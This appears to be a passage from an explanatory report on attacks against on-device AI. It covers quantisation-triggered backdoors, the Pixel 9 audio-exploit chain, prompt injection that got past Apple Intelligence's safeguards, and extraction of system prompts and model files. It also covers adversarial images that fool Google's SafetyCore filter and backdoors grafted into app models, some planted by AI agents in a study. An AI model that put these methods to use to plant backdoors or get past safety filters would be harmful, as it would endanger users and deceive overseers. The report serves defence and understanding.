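A developer can also try to disrupt a possible backdoor by adding small random changes, or noise, to the weights before quantising. In the toy case, raising 0.509 by 0.002 makes both weights round to 26, so the difference disappears. Adding noise worked for Ma and colleagues, but only in the right amount. As they added more, the backdoor first faded and then came back, because the noise had undone the retraining that hid it. Even more noise reduced the model's accuracy.

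Egashira and colleagues had similar results with GGUF. The best noise level for one Qwen model was ten times the level that was enough for Llama, and at that higher level Llama began to lose ability. They found these levels by testing several on models they had poisoned themselves. A developer who does not know whether a model is poisoned cannot tell when the backdoor is gone. *ReQOR* (2026) addresses this problem with a defence that can be set up without examples of the attack. The defence uses harmless inputs to find how quantisation changes the model's internal workings, then repairs those changes.

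Such a repair targets backdoors that depend on quantisation. Ordinary backdoors are already in the original model, and quantising it does not reliably remove them. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents edited backdoors directly into models that handle both images and text. The AI model Opus 5.5 put one into ShieldGemma 2, which screens images for harmful content, and it still worked every time after either 4-bit or 8-bit quantisation. In several other models, quantisation stopped the backdoor but also made them give wrong or garbled answers to normal inputs.

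## Do AI features make a phone easier to take over?

AI features can make a phone easier to take over because many of them process messages and files before the owner opens them. An attacker can then reach flawed code on the phone just by sending a message or file. In January 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, showed how an attacker could take full control of Google's Pixel 9 phone with audio messages that the owner never had to open.

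### From an audio message to the kernel

Google Messages automatically transcribes incoming audio. To do this, the phone must first decode the recording, which means turning the compressed file back into sound. The transcription feature could use every decoder on the phone, including one from Dolby for the sound formats of films and TV shows. People hardly ever send these formats in messages because Android phones have no software for producing them, but an attacker can produce such a file on a computer.

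Dolby supplies the decoder to most phone makers as compiled code. The decoder had a flaw like the one that made ExecuTorch crash on an oversized array, in which a very large size wrapped round to a small number. An attacker could exploit this with a crafted file to run their own code inside the decoder.

The attacker had to guess part of a memory address, with a 1 in 16 chance of being right. A wrong guess crashed the decoder, but it restarted about three seconds later and the attacker could send the file again. On average, the attack would succeed in less than a minute.

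The attacker now controlled only the decoder, which Android keeps in a sandbox with few privileges. But the sandbox allowed the decoder to use BigWave, a part of the Pixel's chip that speeds up video decoding. The decoder reached BigWave through a driver, the code that operates hardware for the system. This driver ran in the kernel and could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. Google Project Zero (2026) used this flaw to change the kernel's data, get root and switch off SELinux, which normally restricts even root. The finished exploit took a photo and sent it to another computer. An attacker with this much control could also copy apps' models and data.

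Both flaws were in ordinary code, and the speech model played no part in the attack. Transcription mattered because it decoded audio automatically, so a stranger could reach the decoder without getting the owner to play the file. Google Project Zero points out that the same flaw is less dangerous on a smart TV that plays audio only from a few trusted streaming services.

Google could have offered transcription without this risk. Project Zero recommends removing rarely used decoders, such as Dolby's, from the automatic transcription step. Since most audio messages use a handful of common formats, few users would notice the change.

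### How much work the attack took

Project Zero estimates that exploiting the Dolby flaw took eight person-weeks, and that a basic exploit for the BigWave driver took three weeks. One researcher found the Dolby flaw in less than two days, and another found the BigWave flaw in less than one. These figures exclude about three weeks spent preparing to study the decoder and about four weeks spent building a tool to analyse drivers, but the team can reuse much of that work.

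The attack would have taken longer if two of the Pixel 9's protections had worked as documented. Standard Android limits the requests that the decoder can make to the kernel, but the Pixel 9 lacked this filter, which Project Zero thinks would have added at least a person-month of work. Android also tries to load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, but this didn't work on Pixel phones because of a problem known since 2016. If that problem had been fixed, the attack would have taken about six more weeks, and the researchers say they might have given up. The effort they report is partly specific to the Pixel 9, since several other Android phones they tested had the request filter.

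These were also expert researchers, and few criminals could repeat their work in the same time. A government or a spyware company could.

### Why Pixel owners waited 193 days

| Date | Event | Days since the report to Dolby |
|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Dolby | 0 |
| September 18 | The first fixes reach ChromeOS, Google's laptop system | 84 |
| October 8 | The Pixel team receives Dolby's fix | 104 |
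| October 15 | Project Zero publishes the flaw | 111 |
| November 12 | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to ship a fix | 139 |
| January 5, 2026 | Pixel ships its fix | 193 |

Pixel's fix came in early January, 54 days after Samsung's and 82 days after the flaw became public. Pixel also fixed the BigWave flaw in early January, though that flaw had been public since September 19. Pixel 9 owners therefore went almost three months without a fix for either flaw while both were public.

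Dolby and Google share the blame fairly evenly. The Pixel team waited 104 days for Dolby's fix, then took another 89 to ship it.

Low severity ratings probably contributed. Android rated the Dolby flaw only Moderate because it gave an attacker control of a restricted process, though Samsung rated it Critical. Google initially rated the BigWave flaw Moderate too, apparently because ordinary apps could not reach the driver directly. But a stranger could use the Dolby flaw to get into a process that could reach the driver, then use the BigWave flaw to take control of the phone.

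Dolby's advisory mentioned a "possible increased risk" if an attacker combined the flaw with other known Pixel flaws. Project Zero considers this inaccurate because the Dolby flaw alone lets an attacker run code in the decoder, and almost every modern attack needs another flaw to escape a sandbox. Android has since changed its rules and will rate future flaws of this type Critical.

Other Android phones may have received the fix later than the Pixel. Google can update some system libraries through its app store, but Dolby's decoder is not part of Android, so each phone maker has to send out the fix, sometimes after a mobile carrier approves it.

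### Why the attack failed on Apple devices

iPhones and Macs contain the same Dolby decoder, but Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on them so far, because the compiler added checks to the Apple version that stop a crafted file from writing past the end of a memory area. Project Zero suggests that Dolby should provide similar protection on every platform.

Apple's newest devices also have hardware that can catch some misuse of memory. It would have made a kernel flaw like BigWave's harder to exploit, though not impossible. It would not have stopped the Dolby flaw by itself, because the decoder manages its own memory in an unusual way. Pixel phones have had comparable hardware since the Pixel 8, but Google leaves it off unless the owner turns on Advanced Protection, a stricter security mode. Such protections cost money and slow devices somewhat.

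### The Pixel 10

In May 2026 Google Project Zero (2026) described a version of the attack for the Pixel 10. Adapting the Dolby exploit was fairly easy and mostly meant updating memory locations. The Pixel 10 has no BigWave driver, so the researchers looked at a new video driver from the same developers.

They found a serious flaw in two hours. The driver was supposed to give programs access to a small area of memory that controls the video hardware, but it did not limit how much memory they could request. A program could therefore request an area large enough to include the kernel, then rewrite the kernel's code. The full exploit took less than a day to write, compared with three weeks for the basic BigWave exploit.

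Google rated this flaw High from the start and fixed it in 71 days, in February 2026. This was the first Android driver flaw that this researcher reported to be fixed within 90 days of the vendor learning of it. The complete attack works only on phones running the December 2025 security update or an older one.

The speed of this work makes automatic decoding look riskier, because sandboxing a decoder helps much less if an attacker can find a way out in an afternoon. The problem also extends beyond research. Google's threat analysts have reported 16 Android driver flaws that attackers have used since 2023.

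### Steering Apple's on-device model with text

A language model can also be misled by the text it reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into that text and the model follows them. For example, a scammer might put instructions in an email that an app summarises with a language model.

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, includes a small on-device language model that other companies' apps can use. Researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, got past the model's safeguards and made it produce output they chose. Their paper, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, reports that they succeeded in 76% of tests on 100 random prompts.

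The example RSAC published made the model insult the user. RSAC warns that an attacker could have done more in apps that give the model access to private data, such as health and fitness data in SmartGym and family videos in VLLO. It does not describe stealing anything from either app, and it has seen no sign of real attacks.

RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million people used vulnerable apps. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one. The estimate is very rough, because that assumption alone allows for a tenfold difference.

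Prompt injection does not take over the phone, because the attacker gets no root access and the sandbox still keeps the app out of other apps' files. The damage depends on what the app lets the model do. If the fictional bank used the model only to summarise customers' messages, an attacker might be able to make a fraudulent payment request look genuine. If the bank also let the model prepare payments, the attacker might be able to change the recipient. Apple's own features draw on messages, photos and schedules, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*, so a similar attack on those features could expose more.

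RSAC told Apple about the problem on October 15, 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. This fix is probably less final than the one for Dolby's decoder, because a defence against prompt injection has to block wordings that nobody has tried yet, while a correct memory check stops any file from writing past a limit.

### Mass attacks that need no AI feature

Attackers can take over phones without exploiting AI features. In November 2026, the French security company Sekoia described a campaign that attacked iPhones and Android phones through web pages. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* (2026) attributes the campaign to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Sekoia has moderate to high confidence in this attribution, according to IntelFusions' *Russia's APT29 hijacks websites to hack unpatched phones* (2026).

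The attackers put malicious code on real websites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer and a US chemical industry association, and built copies of well-known sites. They reached most widely through a supply chain attack on Plerdy, a Ukrainian company whose analytics script runs on thousands of websites. The script carried the attackers' code from August 27 to September 3, according to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026). Like a malicious SDK in an app, the code ran wherever a site's owner had added the script.

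The code checked each visitor's device and chose an attack to match. On iPhones with iOS 18.5, the attackers could take messages, passwords, photos and location history. On older iPhones, they targeted cookies, which can give access to online accounts. On Android, they took saved Wi-Fi passwords and data from the Chrome browser. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* that Sekoia did not establish how many phones the attackers compromised.

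Apple and Google had fixed all the flaws before the campaign began, so an up-to-date phone was safe from these attacks. Turning off AI features would have made no difference. The victim had to visit a web page, so the campaign was not strictly zero-click, despite the headline. The Dolby attack only required the victim's phone to receive messages.

Criminals now use similar tools on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that a surveillance company's customer was using in February 2025. A suspected Russian espionage group had it by that summer, and criminals operating from China were using it later that year. Their version searched notes for wallet recovery phrases, much as SparkCat searched photos. According to SecurityWeek, the mobile security company iVerify called this the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iOS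 devices.

A newer kit, DarkSword, combined six flaws to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found that several groups had used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The APT29 campaign also used it. An expensive exploit can spread well beyond its first users, and an exploit for an AI feature presumably could too.

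For most people, an out-of-date browser or operating system is therefore a more immediate danger than automatic transcription. But public reports may exaggerate the difference, because researchers can more easily discover a campaign that infects hundreds of websites than a few messages sent to chosen people. Updating also works better against the web attacks, since Pixel 9 owners could not have installed a fix for the Dolby flaw before January 2026.

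Even for web attacks, updating may not always be enough. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that targeted iPhones in over 47 countries between May and November 2026. Tapping an ad and loading its page was enough to infect a vulnerable phone. The operators accidentally exposed some of their code, which included a branch for iPhones already patched against DarkSword. That branch referred to an exploit file for iOS 26.3, but the file was missing, so the code does not show whether the exploit worked.

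## How does someone who controls a device take the model and its data?

Someone who takes over a phone, or roots their own, can usually copy the models on it even if the developers encrypted them. The fictional bank can encrypt its face model file, but the app has to decrypt the model before the processor can use it, which puts a readable copy in the phone's memory. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happens however many times the developer has encrypted the file. The main exception is a model that runs inside a trusted execution environment, which root users normally cannot read.

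### Finding the model file in the app

An Android app comes as a package, a compressed archive that anyone can open on a computer. The models are typically in its assets folder, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), and many have a recognisable file extension such as .tflite. An attacker can copy them from there without root access or even a phone. Researchers call this static extraction because the app never has to run.

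The file names do not always help. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, checked 100 apps that use machine learning and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention. They therefore also looked at folder names, file sizes and the app's code libraries. To tell encrypted models from readable ones, they measured each file's entropy, which is how unpredictable its bytes are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

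where pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. A byte has 256 possible values. If all of them are equally common, every pᵢ is 1/256 and H is 8, the maximum. Encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models score almost 8, while most unencrypted ones scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues drew the line at 7.99. Compressed files can also score high, so they excluded those by file type.

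Some apps download their models after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine learning libraries but no models. An attacker has to run such an app once to get the file, and needs root access if the app keeps it in private storage. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) reproduces code from an app that instead saves a language model in the phone's shared documents folder.

### Copying the model from memory

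If the bank encrypts its model, an attacker can still copy it from memory while the app is running. This is called dynamic extraction. The attacker installs the app on a phone they control, usually a rooted one, and starts a face check. They then monitor how the app uses memory with an instrumentation tool, which inserts code into a running app.

Sun and colleagues usually waited until the app was about to release a large block of memory, then copied the block before it was released. By then the app had finished decrypting the model. Programs also release memory through a small number of standard functions, which are easy to watch. The method worked for 12 of the 15 apps whose results they list.

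The attacker still has to recognise the model among the copied blocks. Names of common layers, such as "conv1" and "relu", often identify it. If the format is unknown, the block's size can help. Programmers usually reserve as much memory for a decrypted file as the encrypted one took up, so a block of exactly that size is probably the model.

Extra encryption did not stop this method. A loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. Sun and colleagues found the decrypted archive in one block of memory and a decrypted model in another. The developers of a malware detector left their model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features it takes as input, since nobody can use the model without knowing those features. The researchers recovered the list by intercepting the app's decryption function.

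Dynamic extraction can fail if an app manages memory in an unusual way or decrypts its model with unfamiliar code. In their survey of attacks on mobile AI, Huang and colleagues stress that custom encryption and custom runtimes make stealing a model difficult. But attackers who use their own phones can try as often as they like.

Doing the same on someone else's phone is harder. Malware in another app needs root to read the bank app's memory and must wait until the customer uses the face check. A malicious SDK inside the bank's app would not need root.

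### Recovering a model from compiled code

A developer can also compile a model, which turns each of its operations into a function in machine code. The attacker can run the compiled program but cannot easily inspect or retrain the model inside it.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reverses this process. It first uses a decompiler to translate machine code into something closer to what a programmer would write. A language model then helps to identify each function's operation, such as convolution, from this code. The tool also runs the program and monitors its memory to find the weights and the order of the operations. Almost any input in the right format works, because every input passes through the whole network.

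The tool recovered nearly identical models from 88 programs whose models had not been quantised. It did less well on eight quantised ones, where it also had to work out how to turn the stored integers back into ordinary weights. For those eight, the recovered models' top answer was correct 72% of the time on average. All 96 programs came from 12 common network designs, so an unusual design might be harder to recover. The attacker needs the complete program and must be able to watch it run, which is about the same access that dynamic extraction requires.

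### How many apps give up their models?

Sun and colleagues ran the best-known survey of how well apps protect their models. Two later studies are *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) and *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). All three studied Android apps but counted different things.

| Study | Apps searched | Apps with models | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 from Google Play and two Chinese stores | 1,468 | 602 apps (41%) had unencrypted models; extraction worked on 18 of 29 apps with encrypted ones |
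| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 from Google Play | 1,511 | Researchers could run the AI feature themselves in 1,250 apps (83%) |
| *THEMIS* | 63,121 from Google Play | 403 | Researchers copied all 1,345 unencrypted models and 19 of 21 encrypted ones |

The results from 2020 and 2024 are now mainly historical. Sun and colleagues' 41% also combines stores that differed widely. Only 26% of the machine learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66% in the largest Chinese store they searched.

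According to a table in their paper, the researchers extracted models from 18 of 29 protected apps, or 62%, though the paper is often cited for a figure of 66%. Those 29 were the apps in which they managed to start the AI feature, out of 866 with encrypted models. Many of the others they tried were banking or loan apps that required a local bank account. The sample is therefore too small and selective to give a reliable rate for all protected apps. However, vendors sell the same model to many developers, and the 18 extracted models affected 347 apps.

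Ren and colleagues' 83% measures how often their tool could use a model inside its app, not how often it could copy one. The tool finds the functions through which an app uses its model, then calls them with the attacker's own pictures while the app is running. The attacker gets unlimited answers without having to decrypt or understand the model file. This worked in 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models. Most failures came from limitations in the analysis tools. The study appeared in 2024, but its apps date from September 2021.

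The most recent figures, from *THEMIS*, suggest that encryption is still rare, since 98% of the models it found were unencrypted. The true share of unencrypted models is probably lower, because the researchers searched for LiteRT files with recognisable names, and a developer who encrypts a model may well rename it too. They copied 19 of the 21 encrypted models, while Sun and colleagues' method copied only seven. Part of the improvement came from tracking the app's function calls to recover missing details, such as what input a model expects. Extraction took about a minute in a skin cancer app with encrypted models.

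None of these studies shows how well apps protect local language models. Most apps in the two older studies predate such models, and *THEMIS* chose app categories related to image recognition. *TZ-LLM* (2025) warns that jailbroken phones can leak a company's language model, but its figure for how many apps protect their models comes from an earlier study. There is little reason to expect language models to be safer than other models in ordinary memory. According to *FlexServe* (2026), an attacker who controls the kernel can steal the weights while the model is running.

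There is less evidence about iPhone apps. Huang and colleagues describe a study that extracted Core ML models from iOS apps by searching for their file extensions, and used the Android versions of iPhone apps to prepare attacks on the iPhone versions. An attacker may therefore be able to get what they need from the bank's Android app if the bank protects its model only on iPhones.

Models that come with the phone can also be extracted, on Android as well as on Apple devices. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the model from an Android system service that detects sensitive images.

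### What is a copied model worth?

A commercial model can be worth a lot. Sun and colleagues report that a licence to use one vendor's face recognition offline costs $50,000 to $200,000 a year. They estimate that a thief could save about $772,000 in development costs. Of that, $725,000 is a year's pay for five engineers, so the estimate would be much lower for a smaller team.

A vendor's model is also only as safe as the least protected app that contains it. One model for liveness detection, which checks that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. If the bank bought this model from its vendor, an attacker could steal it from another customer's app, even if the bank protected its own app perfectly.

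A thief may not need to extract the model. Developers often ship the vendor's licence file unprotected in the app, so they can copy it and use the SDK without paying. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence. One licence appeared in apps from twelve companies, which suggests illegal copying.

The loss is small if the stolen model is already public. Many developers use free pre-trained models from public repositories. The language model in the shared documents folder was a public download, so encrypting it would not have kept anything secret.

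But a public model may come with private additions. The bank could adapt a free language model to its own products and ship the changes as a LoRA adapter, the small add-on file described earlier. The adapter would contain most of what the bank had paid for, and a competitor who copied it could download the base model for free.

### Keys and prompts inside the app

Many AI apps also use a larger model on a server. For this they need an API key, a code that tells the provider which account to bill. A developer who puts the key in the app gives it to everyone who downloads the app.

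*LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 11 exposed their credentials for the model provider. The researchers could get around at least one restriction, such as a limit on free questions, in 127 of the apps, often because the app enforced the limit on the phone and the server did not check it. Their automated tool then scanned 2,950 apps and obtained free, unrestricted use of the language model in 120. The apps' developers would typically have to pay for any misuse.

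In early 2026, the news site Cybernews published a larger study of 38,630 Android apps that advertise AI features. According to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*, 72% of the apps contained at least one "hardcoded secret" (a credential or similar detail written into the code). That figure overstates the problem, because more than 81% of the secrets related to Google Cloud, and these included project identifiers, which do not give access by themselves. Keys for language models were rare.

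More seriously, a few apps contained working keys that gave full control of the developer's payment system. The researchers also found 285 databases that anyone could open without a password, and 42% of them contained signs of earlier break-ins.

A key can also become more dangerous after the app ships. For years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secret and could go into apps. In February 2026, the security company Truffle Security reported that these keys also work for Gemini, Google's AI model, if the developer has enabled Gemini in the same cloud project. CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* explains that the developer gets no warning. An attacker with such a key can run up charges and may be able to read files that the project has uploaded to Gemini.

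The number of affected apps is unclear. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* reports Google keys in 39.5% of 250,000 apps, but a key only poses this risk if its project uses Gemini. CloudSEK scanned the 10,000 most-installed Android apps and, according to SecurityWeek, found dozens of keys that gave access to Gemini.

Apps can also reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues recovered the prompt in 22 of 24 apps that added it on the phone, usually by reading the request that the app sent to the server. The other two ran a local model and so sent no request, but someone who controls the phone could still look for their prompts in the app's files or memory.

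Keeping the prompt on the server helps only somewhat. Ibrahim and colleagues extracted 34 of 58 server-side prompts by asking the model cleverly worded questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the applications it tested revealed their prompts in conversation. A leaked prompt may only embarrass the developer. For example, two of the apps in *LM-Scout* told the model to claim to be a more advanced version than it was. But one popular travel planner included a map service's key in its prompt, so anyone who obtained the prompt could use the key.

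### The user's data

An attacker needs only one phone to copy the bank's model, and it can be their own. To read the data stored on customers' phones, they have to break into each phone separately. But if the developer carelessly left a key in the app to a server database of every customer's records, the attacker can read them all without access to any customer's phone.

Malware can find more private data on a phone that runs a language model locally. As *FlexServe* notes, apps give these models chat history and the contents of the screen. This text is in memory while the model is running, and someone who controls the kernel can read it there. Many apps also save conversations so users can return to them.

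An app that searches a user's documents by meaning may also keep a search index. To build one, the app splits the documents into passages and uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, much as the face check does with a picture. It often stores the passages alongside the numbers so that it can show the passages as search results. Someone who steals the index may get the text without opening the original documents. They may also get text from documents the user has deleted, if the app did not update the index.

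Malware can sometimes reach conversations without taking over the phone. In *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026), the security company Oversecured examined popular AI companion apps, which offer virtual friends and romantic partners. One of these apps let any other app on the phone insert scripts into the user's private chat.

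## What can be done with a stolen or altered model?

Someone who has copied a model can use the copy to find inputs that fool the original. In 2025 Guyomard and colleagues used this method to fool an image filter that Google supplies for Android phones. An attacker can also alter the model, or the code around it, to get the answers they want.

### Fooling Google's image filter

The filter is part of SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. Other apps can use it to check whether a picture contains sensitive content such as nudity. At the time of the study, only Google Messages did so. If the model detects nudity, Messages blurs the picture and shows a warning. The check runs on the phone to protect privacy.

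The researchers found the model among the files the service had downloaded. It was not encrypted, and a short marker near the start of the file identified it as a LiteRT model. They then had to work out what its inputs and outputs meant. It took a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returned four numbers between 0 and 1. Some of these numbers were above 0.5 for explicit pictures, and all of them were below 0.5 for harmless ones.

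To attack the copied model, the researchers needed to know how changing each pixel would change its answer. LiteRT calculates only the answer, and the usual way of calculating each pixel's effect does not work on weights stored as integers. The researchers therefore converted the integers back into approximate weights with the rule w ≈ s(q − z) and rebuilt the model in a format that allows the calculation. They saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the original.

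Guyomard and colleagues used the rebuilt model to make small changes to three harmless pictures. The original model classified all three altered pictures as explicit, and Messages blurred them when they arrived on an Android phone. An attacker can use the same method to alter an explicit picture until the model accepts it as harmless. They describe this attack but, for ethical reasons, show no example.

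They conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter completely with any picture, because all Android phones share the same model. Their evidence is too weak to support that. They report no success rate and used only one phone (a Pixel 6) and one version of SafetyCore. They also made their pictures exactly the model's input size and avoided JPEG compression, which would have removed some of the changes. They report no tests on full-size photos, which a phone has to shrink for the model, or on pictures compressed by a messaging service. An altered picture may also stop working when Google updates the model.

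### Why tiny changes are enough

Pictures altered like this are adversarial examples, and making them with the model's structure and weights is a white-box attack. Guyomard and colleagues used a standard method that repeats one small step many times:

x' = clip(x + α·sign(∇L))

- **x** is the current picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1.
- **L** is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is.
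- **∇L** is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases.
- **sign** keeps only the direction, +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall.
- **α** is the size of the step.
- **clip** pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original picture or outside the range from 0 to 1.
- **x'** is the new picture, which becomes x in the next step.

Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights and reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to change the picture so that the loss increases. The researchers' example code takes 100 steps by default and limits the change in each pixel value to 0.01, which is less than three levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

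Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a toy model multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.004. If the score was −0.75 before the attack, it is now about 0.75. Such scores are usually converted to numbers between 0 and 1, which turns the old score into 0.32 and the new one into 0.68, on the other side of the 0.5 threshold.

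Developers can make a model more resistant to adversarial examples by training it on them. This helps only partly, because an attacker can find new examples close to the old ones, and the training often makes the model perform worse.

### How well the attack works on real apps

An app's code can help an attacker fool its model. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested 245 different models from apps they had collected in 2020 and 2021. They counted a model as fooled if an attack worked on at least 80% of the test pictures. Standard attacks fooled only 16 models, or 6.5%. The researchers then worked out from the apps' code how each app prepared its pictures and interpreted the model's answers. With that information, they fooled 116 models, or 47%. Quantisation gave some protection, generally lowering success rates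 by 5–10%.

Deng and colleagues believed that nobody could turn a LiteRT model back into one that provides gradients, so they trained a substitute and attacked the target with pictures that fooled the substitute. Two years later, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models*, automatically converted 92.6% of 244 LiteRT models into a form that provides gradients. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks using substitutes, and the changes to the input were a hundredth of the size. The older results therefore probably understate what an attacker can do now.

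### Adding a hidden branch to a model

An attacker who can replace the model file can add a backdoor instead of searching for misleading pixels. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) did this to finished models without retraining them. They attached a small second network that detects a particular object, the trigger, anywhere in the camera picture. When this network detects the trigger, the attacker's answer replaces the model's own.

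A neural network has no "if" instruction, so the researchers built one from arithmetic:

y = m·t + (1 − m)·f(x)

Here f(x) is the original model's output for picture x, t is the attacker's chosen output, and y is the output that the app receives. m is 1 if the small network classifies the trigger as probably present and 0 if not. When m is 0, the attacker's output drops out of the sum and the app receives the original model's output.

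To train the small network, the researchers pasted five photos of each trigger into about 13,000 public pictures, at varying sizes, angles and brightness. They then tested three triggers on photos taken by 30 people.

| Trigger | Triggers detected | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 98.0% |

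Li and colleagues report a 93.5% success rate for the icon, but that figure also counts photos that had no trigger and correctly did not set off the attack. The 89.3% figure better describes an attacker's chance of success on one attempt, and an attacker can usually try again from another angle.

The phone's owner would hardly notice the change. In five standard image models, the extra branch added less than 2 milliseconds of delay and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

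The researchers also tried to alter 116 apps from Google Play, and 54 still ran normally with the new model inside. Of these, 21 had more than 100,000 downloads. The attack failed on another 34 apps because they were protected against being modified and repackaged. Most of the remaining failures came from model formats and input types that the researchers' tool did not support. The researchers submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners, and it flagged none of them. Most scanners look for suspicious code, and this attack changes only the model.

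One demonstration used a simple face login app. The attacker first runs a photo of the victim through a copy of the model to get the list of numbers that represents the victim's face, then uses that list as the answer t. The app then identifies anyone who holds up the trigger as the victim.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* describes a later attack that uses a different trigger for each picture, hidden in changes too faint to see, and doesn't add a branch. On 89 models from real apps, its success rate was on average 12.5% higher than DeepPayload's. A camera would probably lose these changes, so the attack seems better suited to someone who can give the app a picture file directly.

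### Rewriting the weights

An attacker can also change a model's weights. Changing 16 bytes was enough to flip most of the answers of the Apple model described in the first section. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes adversarial weight attacks, in which an attacker overwrites selected weights to plant a backdoor in a finished model. At the time, these attacks relied heavily on gradients to find which weights to overwrite.

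TYPHON, an attack from 2026, alters a model without using gradients. Phone runtimes treat model files as read-only, so TYPHON first makes an editable copy, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues. *THEMIS*, also by Huang and colleagues, explains how to do this. The layout of LiteRT files is public, so a program can read every part of the model and write it into a new file. TYPHON then calculates the harmful weights directly, with no training. It can make the model generally worse or give it a backdoor, while ordinary inputs still get useful answers.

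Choosing which weights to change is hard because a model may have millions, and changing one to control a single answer can disturb many other answers. The survey gives no success rate for TYPHON. The closest figures come from *THEMIS*, which rewrites weights to hide a mark of ownership in a model. It worked in 327 of 403 real apps (81%) but lowered accuracy by up to 12.8% when the researchers had no labelled data. Rewriting weights in a real app therefore looks feasible, though users might notice the loss of accuracy.

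### Changing what the model sees

An attacker can also tamper with pictures before they reach the model. In the image preparation experiment mentioned in the first section, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023, *Beyond the Model*) inserted code that gave Android apps wrong values for each picture's height, width and rotation. They did not need to know anything about the model, and disguised names in the app's code did not stop them.

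Sang and colleagues inserted the code into 261 (81.56%) of the 320 apps they found that used Google's ML Kit. This figure counts apps that accepted the code, not apps whose AI feature failed. In two example apps, a false rotation stopped face detection and the separation of a person from the background. In Google's sample face detection code, larger false sizes also made the model slower. These tests show that an attacker can break a feature, but not that the attacker can choose its answer.

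The owner of a rooted phone can also replace the camera's pictures. To open an account at the fictional bank in someone else's name, a fraudster could prepare a video of the victim and feed it to the app in place of the live camera. The app receives pixels in the usual format, and they may show no sign that they didn't come from the lens. Security companies call this an injection attack. It avoids the glare, screen edges and paper texture that can give away a photo held up to a camera.

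A copied model makes a false camera feed more dangerous. The fraudster can test videos against the copy as often as they like before sending any to the bank. They can also add the tiny changes of an adversarial example to a video, and the false feed delivers every pixel exactly. If the same changes were on a printed photo, the camera lens and uneven lighting would distort them.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Sang and colleagues tested a false camera feed. The closest evidence is the face login demonstration, in which the model in a simple app was altered. It therefore cannot show how often a false feed would get past a commercial identity check.

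Which attacks work depends largely on where the bank checks the face. If the app checks it and sends the server only a "yes", the fraudster can forge the "yes" without fooling any model. If the server checks the pictures, altering the model on the phone achieves nothing, but a false camera feed still works because the server receives the false pictures.

### Copying the product and probing its training data

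A competitor can use a stolen model as it is or retrain it for a different product. Theft can be hard to prove. According to Huang and colleagues' survey, a thief can hide a mark of ownership by converting the model to another format or changing how the app handles its inputs and outputs.

An attacker may also try to learn about the people whose data trained the model. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct typical training examples from the model itself. Guyomard and colleagues attempted this on SafetyCore and failed, probably because its categories overlap and each covers very varied pictures. A model with a category for each person's face might reveal more. Membership inference, which the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues also covers, tests whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, confirming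 that someone's data was used would reveal their diagnosis. The SafetyCore result comes from a single attempt on one model, so it is weak evidence that medical apps are safe.

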